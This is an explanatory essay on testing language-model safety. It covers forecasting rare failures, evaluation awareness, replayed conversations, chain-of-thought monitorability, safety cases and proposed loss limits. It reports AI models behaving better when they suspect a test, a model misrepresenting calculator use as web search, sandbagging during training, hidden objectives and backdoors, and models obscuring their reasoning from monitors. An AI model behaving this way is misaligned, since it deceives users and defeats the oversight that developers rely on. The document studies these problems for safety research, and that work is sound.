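The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail, which discards information. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one in a thousandth of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. The method has five steps:

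1. The researchers take a sample of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt they measure *p*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they generate many answers and count.
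3. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
5. They extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line in step 4 means that the riskiest of *n* prompts has a probability *p*ₙ that follows a power law:

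$$-\ln p_n = K\,n^{-c}$$

where *K* and *c* come from the fitted line. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top one in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and the top one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour in about 0.2% of attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 in about 1.7%.

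The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and checked whether it fitted.

Many slightly risky prompts can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 86%, although none of the prompts looks dangerous alone. The researchers therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt.

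### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. They then made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results on the remaining prompts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. That margin is wide, but a developer who had seen only safe answers would otherwise have no estimate beyond the rule of three. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted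 a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The probability of one exact answer understates the danger because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would produce that information more than half the time.

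They also tested behaviour that does not involve a malicious user. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

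The line is based on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The sample may also miss the prompts that matter. A backdoor is an extreme case, because prompts that contain the trigger do not lie on the same curve as the others.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they sampled, while a popular model receives billions of prompts. They also drew both sets of prompts from the same source. In real use, attackers change their prompts after seeing what fails, and customers find new uses for a model. Developers could reduce this problem by continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release and updating the forecast.

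### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Tests can also mislead when a model behaves differently because it recognises them. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also counted metagaming, which is reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model's behaviour.

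| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The copy that classified the transcripts relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

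The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, not that it thought about being tested while it worked. The other two columns come closer to showing that, but they miss any awareness the model did not write down.

Evaluation awareness can grow quickly during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that signs of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of one large reinforcement learning run. In work with OpenAI's o3 model, training intended to improve alignment at least doubled these signs. This makes the effect of such training hard to judge, since a model that misbehaves less in later tests may have better tendencies or may suspect more often that it is being tested.

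### How much awareness changes behaviour

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Williams and colleagues found that thoughts about tests affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in ordinary conversations.

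The error in a measured rate depends heavily on how often the model suspects a test without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test only in the 26.8% of cases where it says so, the measured rate will be 7.9%, which is close enough to 10% for most purposes. If it suspects a test every time, the measured rate will be 2%, a fifth of the true figure. Developers can't dismiss the second possibility, given the near-perfect classification of test transcripts.

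A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its results on tests of ability as well as tests of behavior. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Developers often test models on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI has a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which it introduced because newer models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. The set helps OpenAI compare models, but the company cautions in its GPT-5.4 safety report that the error rates do not represent average use.

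In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, which use ordinary conversations instead. Williams and colleagues developed the idea into a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
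3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, with fixed instructions, counts how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same count on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The prompts come from real users, so they contain few signs of a test. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, the classifier labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as in real use. Mentions of alignment tests and metagaming were also rare, slightly rarer than in real use.

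The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. It left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

### How well the replays predicted real use

The replays were good at predicting which problems would get better or worse. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models and both methods could make a prediction. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

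For GPT-5.4, the team set out its hypotheses and fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates. The replays forecast those rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Overall, they did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, which was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2. Where a rate did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays gave the closer forecast in 8 of 11 cases. They are therefore most useful to a developer when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

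The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI's replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. This removed any difference in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the software that runs ChatGPT. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since stopped using different software to generate the replies.

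Calculator hacking was also the method's only success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later trial showed that the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new behaviours, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

Even a perfect forecast would not stay accurate for long. The researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's release than between models. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release may explain part of this variation.

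Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but often not to tell which of two models is safer. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better-behaved model in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

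### Agents and very rare failures

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. An unreleased model also can't safely act on live systems, where it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the responses a coding model would get from its tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no additional information. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past responses from the same tools and read-only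 network services. However, the simulator and judge both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model would detect.

The rule of three also applies to replays. Before testing GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit found none. But at a million replies a day, a behaviour at that rate would still occur 30 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

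The researchers suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. Jones and colleagues' method could also extend the results to rarer failures. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on an ability or tool the old model lacked, because the new model would have no occasion to use it in the old conversations.

### Written reasoning as further evidence

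A test of behaviour records what a model did, but the model's written reasoning may also show why. For example, it may show that the model considered how to cheat while completing a task honestly, which the result alone would not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends using this evidence alongside other safety methods. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers could lose this evidence by how they train models. Google, for example, accidentally penalised written reasoning in training.

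Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer can tell important things about its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that longer reasoning tends to be more informative. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test for comparing models. In one, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the model's behaviour, and an observer tries to detect this influence from the model's reasoning.

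In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over the form of their written reasoning even when told to change it. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning would probably also struggle to disguise it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased with more post-training and longer reasoning.

Later evidence was less favourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined two abilities that should make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which lets the model leave important steps out of the text. The second is controlling what it writes. The paper found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the network's design improved problem-solving without written reasoning,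 while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The March result may therefore not hold for every post-training method.

Both properties are imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. But the link with perplexity is a problem for developers, who try to lower perplexity to make models more capable. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and argues that all leading developers should publish how it looks in their own models, as OpenAI has done. If the link holds, the sharp fall in OpenAI's base-model loss during 2026 would have made its models' reasoning less informative.

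Tests of unreleased models support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Forecasts from replayed conversations may still work fairly well without access to the models' reasoning. When Williams and colleagues repeated their WildChat forecasts of misaligned actions with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Measurements of evaluation awareness are more vulnerable to losing that access, because two of the three depend entirely on what the model writes. If a future model mentioned being tested in 1% of scheming tests, compared with 26.8% for GPT-5.2, developers could not tell from that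 figure whether the model suspected tests less often or just wrote down its suspicions less often.

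## Safety arguments built on this evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It must explain why evidence such as a loss curve or a table of test results shows that a model is safe to release. Non-mechanistic knowledge can support a fairly strong case that a particular model lacks a particular dangerous ability, though later changes to the model can invalidate that case. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a model capable of serious harm will refrain from causing it.

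### What goes into a safety case

Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. In 1988 a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to argue in a safety case that their own installations were safe, instead of only following a regulator's rules.

A written safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed serious design flaws, largely because they assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant it was safe.

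Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. The developer describes the model together with the software and people around it, and names the outcomes that would be unacceptable. It then works out what the model would have to do to bring about each outcome, and argues that this is sufficiently unlikely. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

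- Inability: the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting.
- Control: measures around the model would prevent the outcome even if the model tried to cause it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the outcome but would not.
- Deference: AI advisers with a record of good judgement consider the system safe.

Behavioural tests and training experiments mostly provide evidence about inability and trustworthiness. They also provide evidence about whether the next model will stay within a known margin of the current one, which developers need to establish when they plan ahead.

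The more steps a safety argument depends on, the less likely it is to hold. If a case has five independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the argument has a 77% chance of holding. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators withdraw approval quickly if new evidence appears.

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

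### The claim that a model cannot do something

Goemans and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a template in 2024 for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attacker could use the model, lists the tasks the model would have to perform, and chooses tests that stand in for those tasks. If the model fails the tests, the developer argues that it would fail the real tasks too.

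This argument is strongest when the tests are easier than the real task. A model that cannot break into a deliberately weakened practice system is unlikely to break into a bank. But once the model passes the easy test, the developer can no longer use this argument and has to design a harder test, even if the model still could not break into a bank. Harder tests are difficult to design for some abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

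Data removal gives better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score alone, because the filtered biology models still lacked the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining. Failed retraining is informative because retraining usually succeeds when the ability is present. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations.

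Elicitation is still the weakest step. A failed attempt shows only that one team did not find the ability with the methods and time it had. The password-locked models also did not resist retraining. If a model deliberately avoided good answers during reinforcement learning, the training would have little to reward, and the ability might stay hidden.

Some developers no longer had enough evidence to argue that their models lacked a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to build biological weapons. The tests had not proved that the models could give such help either.

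### The claim that the next model will stay within a margin

Before an expensive training run, developers want to know that the resulting model will not cross a danger threshold. The argument that it will not rests mainly on scaling laws and score forecasts. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can use this argument. The company committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. It also committed to testing at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned a buffer so that a model that passed one round of tests would be unlikely to become dangerous before the next.

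The required size of the buffer depends on the test. Under the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, with an exponent of 0.2, a model that scores 30% would score about 40% after a fourfold increase in compute. On that test, a buffer of less than 10 percentage points would be too small.

The weakest step is the assumption that developers will make the next model in much the same way as the last. When they don't, a buffer can run out much sooner, as OpenAI's loss record shows. A buffer of 0.05 in loss would have lasted more than two years at the rate Cotra and Denain measured before the acceleration of early 2026, but less than four months at the rate they measured afterward.

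### The claim that a model will not choose to do harm

Once a model can cause serious harm, a developer that relies on the model itself for safety has to argue that the model will not do so. The evidence includes low rates of misbehaviour in tests and replayed conversations, written reasoning without signs of bad intent, and experiments on which kinds of training make misbehaviour more common.

The last kind of evidence is still new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it in several training set-ups. They hope it will let developers address the causes of misaligned traits instead of the symptoms.

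A simple calculation shows why these pressures matter. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose every answer with some trait earns Δ more reward than an otherwise similar answer without it, and β is the strength of the penalty. If *p* is the share of answers with the trait, full training changes its odds as follows:

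$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

A trait that appears in one answer in 1,000 before this stage would appear in about 2% of answers afterward if Δ/β is 3, and in about 29% if it is 6. A developer who measured the trait beforehand and found it negligible could be badly wrong about the finished model.

Even when developers measure the finished model, it remains hard to predict from its record in ordinary situations how it will behave in the rare ones where harm would be serious. Good behaviour in tests is ambiguous because the model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, replays of ordinary conversations cannot rule out failures rarer than a few per million. A model may never have had a real opportunity to do great harm, in which case its record contains no relevant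 cases.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer is planning a new model and worries that it might help unskilled people attack computer systems. The developer has a test of 200 hacking tasks. Its experts judge that a model scoring below 50% would give such people little help, so the developer sets the danger threshold at 50%.

The developer predicts a score of 30% from the results of small models. Its past forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, so it adds two standard deviations and plans for a score of up to 40%. The trained model solves 66 of the 200 tasks, or 33%. Allowing for chance in the choice of tasks, the 95% interval is about 27 to 40%. The developer concludes that the model is safely below the threshold and releases it.

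Every step in this argument is reasonable, but the margin covers only the kinds of error the developer has already seen. Several ordinary events could use it up.

**Better elicitation.** The developer gave the model one attempt at each task. Suppose the model always solves 25% of the tasks, never solves 55%, and solves each of the remaining 20% on two attempts in five. Its average is then the measured 33%. An attacker who can make ten attempts and check the results would almost always succeed on the last group, raising the score to 45%. Better software around the model could add the other five points. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods and used one to predict scores on a well-known programming test at the start of 2026. It predicted 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents.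 The 33-point gap is more than three times the hypothetical developer's margin.

The developer may post-train the model further after release without changing the base model. Jared Kaplan's figures for earlier models, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much such work can achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. If each index point raises the log-odds of solving a task by 0.1, a 10-point gain would raise the hacking score from 33% to 57%, and a gain of about 7 points would reach the threshold.

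The 200 tasks fall into ten groups of 20. The model solves 16 of the 20 tasks that involve industrial control systems (80%) and about 28% of the rest, for an average of 33%. That average understates the danger if an attacker needs help only with control systems. Forecasting the average would not have revealed the danger either, because individual abilities often don't follow the smooth curves that averages do.

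| Stage | Score | Position relative to the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% | 20 points below |
| Forecast with margin | 40% | 10 points below |
| Test of the finished model | 33% | 17 points below |
| Ten attempts at each task | 45% | 5 points below |
| Post-training worth 10 index points | 57% | Above |
| Control-system tasks alone | 80% | Above |

The developer could restore part of the claim by repeating the test with the best tools available, many attempts, and fine-tuning on similar tasks, then comparing this higher score with the threshold. To check that these methods work, it could first try to use them to recover an ability that colleagues had deliberately hidden in another copy of the model.

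The safety argument could also include a rule for repeating the test. If the model gained 3 points on the index, its expected score would be about 40%, so a developer wanting to keep a 10-point margin would test again by the time the model had gained that much. A company can do this if the model runs on its own computers. If it publishes the parameters, it cannot recall them, so its argument has to cover everything that other people might later do to the model.

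Separate thresholds for each kind of task would catch the problem with control systems, but 20 tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that solved 6 of 20 would score 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 54%, so the developer could not rule out a true success rate of 50%. With 30 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would be about 21 to 40%.

More testing would not restore the claim for the control systems, because the model can already do those tasks. The developer would have to add safeguards, remove the ability and test again, or withdraw the model.

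### Should loss set the limit?

Competing developers could make their margins easier to defend by agreeing to limit how far their models improve. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

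The timing had much to do with automated research. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm that followed METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI. METR considered anything from 30% faster to three times as fast plausible. If AI systems keep finding more efficient training methods, a limit on computing power will permit ever stronger models. A limit on loss would still apply, regardless of how developers improved the models or whether people or AI systems did the research.

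Pachocki expects further falls in loss to bring transformative abilities, but he concedes that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls. He therefore wants developers to write safety cases for these future models, and to try to break those cases, before anyone uses the models.

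Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he welcomes shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, developers can move the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. oaoage gives some of the figures behind the first objection:

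| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. This is strong evidence against using loss alone. Pachocki also asks for other measurements, so this does not refute his proposal, but the proposal does not yet specify them.

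A developer acting in bad faith could easily game the measure. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.68 and the limit forbids anything below 0.70. The developer could make the model divert 3% of its probability to meaningless tokens. Every correct token would then get 97% of its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, to 0.71. The model would still rank the meaningful tokens in the same order and be just as useful. An auditor with full access could find this trick but could not find every subtler one, such as leaving out training text that resembles the test.

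Differences in how models split text into tokens can distort comparisons of their loss, even when developers act in good faith. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a text equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token will be 0.54 when the other's is 0.70. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is not hard to adjust for, and measuring loss per character would do it. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but thinks any rule that covers only pretraining is insufficient.

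Another objection is that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train, a worry of Anthropic's that Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that these improvements would accumulate, and that developers would probably abandon the slowdown suddenly if, for example, China stole them. He prefers caps on computing power. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose reaction appears in Don't Worry About the Vase, nevertheless calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

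Kaplan proposes jointly tracking overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and to work with outside evaluators. He admits that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

The two scientists agree that developers need several measures and that monitoring has to improve. Limits on both loss and a broad index of ability would avoid the most obvious failure of using either alone, because together they would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. But neither limit establishes what evidence would justify going past it, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

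### Whether safety claims need mechanistic evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to see inside their models because training could produce one that deceives people or seeks power, and it might hide this from anyone who only watched its behaviour. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI and said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress in abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

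Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods explain only part of what a model computes, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He doesn't expect behavioural methods alone to be any more reliable. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since even an unreliable check can catch something the others miss.

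How much an extra safety check helps depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. If behavioural tests and internal monitors each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their failures are independent, only 4% get past both, compared with 20% if they miss the same models. Internal evidence is useful partly because it is likely to fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do. For example, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Behavioural results alone could not have shown how much the model's awareness of being tested was improving its scores.

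*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. Auditors with access to the parameters can also fine-tune the model and use its gradients to search for prompts that cause failures. Access to the training data and the developer's own test results helps them decide where to look.

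Casper and colleagues' argument about access is partly independent of Amodei's, because fine-tuning a model to reveal a hidden ability requires access to its parameters but not an explanation of its computations. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that safety cases can do without mechanistic understanding.

An Anthropic experiment bears on both positions. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model whose hidden aim was to exploit known errors in the systems that reward models during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the aim using a mixture of interpretability, behavioural attacks and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send prompts, and failed. The result supports giving auditors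 wider access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. The researchers also knew there was something to find, because they had planted the aim.

Wider access does not guarantee that the public can check the conclusions. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but outside readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic will not release. Kahn also reports that Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided its computing resources between making models more capable and making them safer.

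Barez and colleagues share Amodei's worry about behavioural methods, which they say cannot reliably deal with a model that behaves well to conceal its aims. They also say it is unclear whether today's mechanistic methods can. On present evidence, behavioural methods do leave the gap Amodei describes, and interpretability does not yet fill it, as Nanda argues.

### Certifying things that nobody fully understands

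Some people reply that society relies on many things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for similar reasons that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI system's accuracy has been carefully tested than about whether they can explain its decisions.

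Medicine also shows the danger of trusting a plausible mechanism. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that were linked to sudden death. A randomised trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular beats. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A safety case that relied on a partial mechanistic account of a language model could fail in the same way.

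Trials of this kind are reliable because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring its effects. Patients do react to being in a trial, so researchers don't tell them whether they received the drug or a placebo. Bridge engineers don't need this precaution, because steel bends as much under a test load as under the same weight of traffic.

Engineering tests fail when this condition does not hold. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, partly from steering wheel movement, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were precise and repeatable, but they did not reflect emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and European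 regulators later made road tests compulsory.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, as a side effect of training that rewards whatever its graders approve of. Its behaviour may also adapt to the methods used to check it, as bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic that worked well in its original trial. The comparison with medicine and engineering therefore works for claims about a model's accuracy on ordinary questions, or about knowledge it cannot recover even after retraining, but is much weaker for claims about what a capable model would choose to do.

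Replaying real conversations is the closest equivalent of road-testing a car, because the conversations contain few clues that the model is being tested. But while a regulator can road-test a car without much danger, nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would.
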